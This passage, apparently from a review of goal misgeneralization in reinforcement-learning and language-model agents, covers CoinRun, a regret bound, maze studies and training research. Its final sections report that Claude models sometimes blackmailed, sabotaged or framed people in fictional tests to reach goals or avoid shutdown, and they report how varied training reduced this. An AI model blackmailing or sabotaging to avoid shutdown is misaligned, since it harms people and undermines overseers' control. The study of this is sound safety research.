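A classifier's mistakes can be found by comparing its answers with the labels, but a low return doesn't show whether an agent lacks competence or has the wrong goal. The same behaviour can also fit many goals. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, which suggests that it was trying to move right rather than to reach the wall.

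During training, the network has a second output, the *critic*, which predicts future reward and so guides changes to the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference, so it had learned a different proxy from the policy.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralization. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a fixed rule and reacting mechanically to what is in front of it. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first probability is higher but the return is low. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong place were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the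 researchers constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. They say an agent has a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they judge by whether a little more training would let it do the task well. Otherwise, they count the failure as a lack of competence.

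### A bound for unseen tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a coverage theorem for agents that learn to cooperate from recordings, for example as robots in a warehouse. Let $J_z(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $z$, and suppose the trained policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ of the best on every training task $z_i$. Its regret on a new task is then at most

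$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+2L\,\min_i d(z_i,z_{\text{test}}).$$

The distance $d$ measures how much two tasks differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions. The constant $L$ comes from the smoothness assumption that any policy's return changes by at most $L\,d$ between two tasks. The factor of 2 appears because this change can occur for both the trained policy and the best policy on the new task.

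In their experiments, training on several tasks instead of one improved performance on unseen tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average. Adding more recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones.

The experiments don't show whether better performance on new tasks comes from greater competence, a better goal, or both. The bound doesn't rule out a wrong goal either. For example, the coin might be at the end of the nearest training level but in the middle of the test level. A policy that runs to the end then earns the full return on the training level and almost nothing on the test level. The smoothness assumption applies to this policy too, so $L\,d$ must be at least about the full return, and the bound then allows any return on the test level. The bound is informative only when no policy does well on the nearest training task and badly on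 the new one, that is, when no proxy goal could cause much harm.

### Which goal does an agent learn when training leaves it open?

If no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from other goals, the network and its training history determine which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training 108 agents in mazes that each contained a single object, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents first on one object and then on another. The test mazes each contained two objects, and the tests covered 276 different pairs.

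Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, yet their choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both studies used image networks in mazes, so there is no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow, even in similar settings.

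Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target. In a simplified version, the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red plus is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between the two features, which raises red to 0.75 and plus to 0.25. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a blue plus, although its most recent goal was a red plus. Because red already has value, the agent learns little about the new shape, much as a shortcut can keep a classifier from learning a core feature.

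The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for features being confused with each other. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it predicted fairly well the choices of agents trained on two objects. A version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order effects explain only a small part of the differences. The experiments used one kind of network and a single run for each training sequence.

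### Language-model agents

Language model agents start from broad pretraining, which might keep them from learning proxy goals or might give them some. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that objects that looked like goals but served no purpose systematically influenced an agent in grid worlds. The paper conjectures that this may come from associations learned in training, such as between keys and progress in games.

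Studies that vary the training environments of language-model agents tend not to measure the agents' goals. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) measured task performance in unfamiliar domains. Environments with richer information and more demanding planning improved it more than realistic ones did. For example, training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, led to better results on SciWorld than training on the more realistic ALFWorld did.

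*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the question. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests that offered an unethical way to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of their earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. The Anthropic researchers kept the users' requests from this training but added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, which were never useful for the request. During reinforcement learning, models trained on the more varied mix improved somewhat faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, although no training environment required the model to act on its own.

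Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and didn't give in. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%. A dataset about a tenth as large, in which users with ethical dilemmas received thoughtful advice, did at least as well, even though the assistant in it faced no temptation. In this experiment, covering the test situations was neither sufficient nor necessary for a large reduction in misaligned behaviour. One possible reason is that refusing a particular temptation is consistent with many goals, while an explanation rules some of them out.

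The results also fit the starting-point account. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training had no similar examples, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. The researchers trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AI that didn't involve blackmail. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

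All these figures measure behaviour in a limited set of tests, and a model can stop blackmailing people in those tests for reasons that don't carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Anthropic has since searched a wider range of simulated deployments and found other concerning behaviour.
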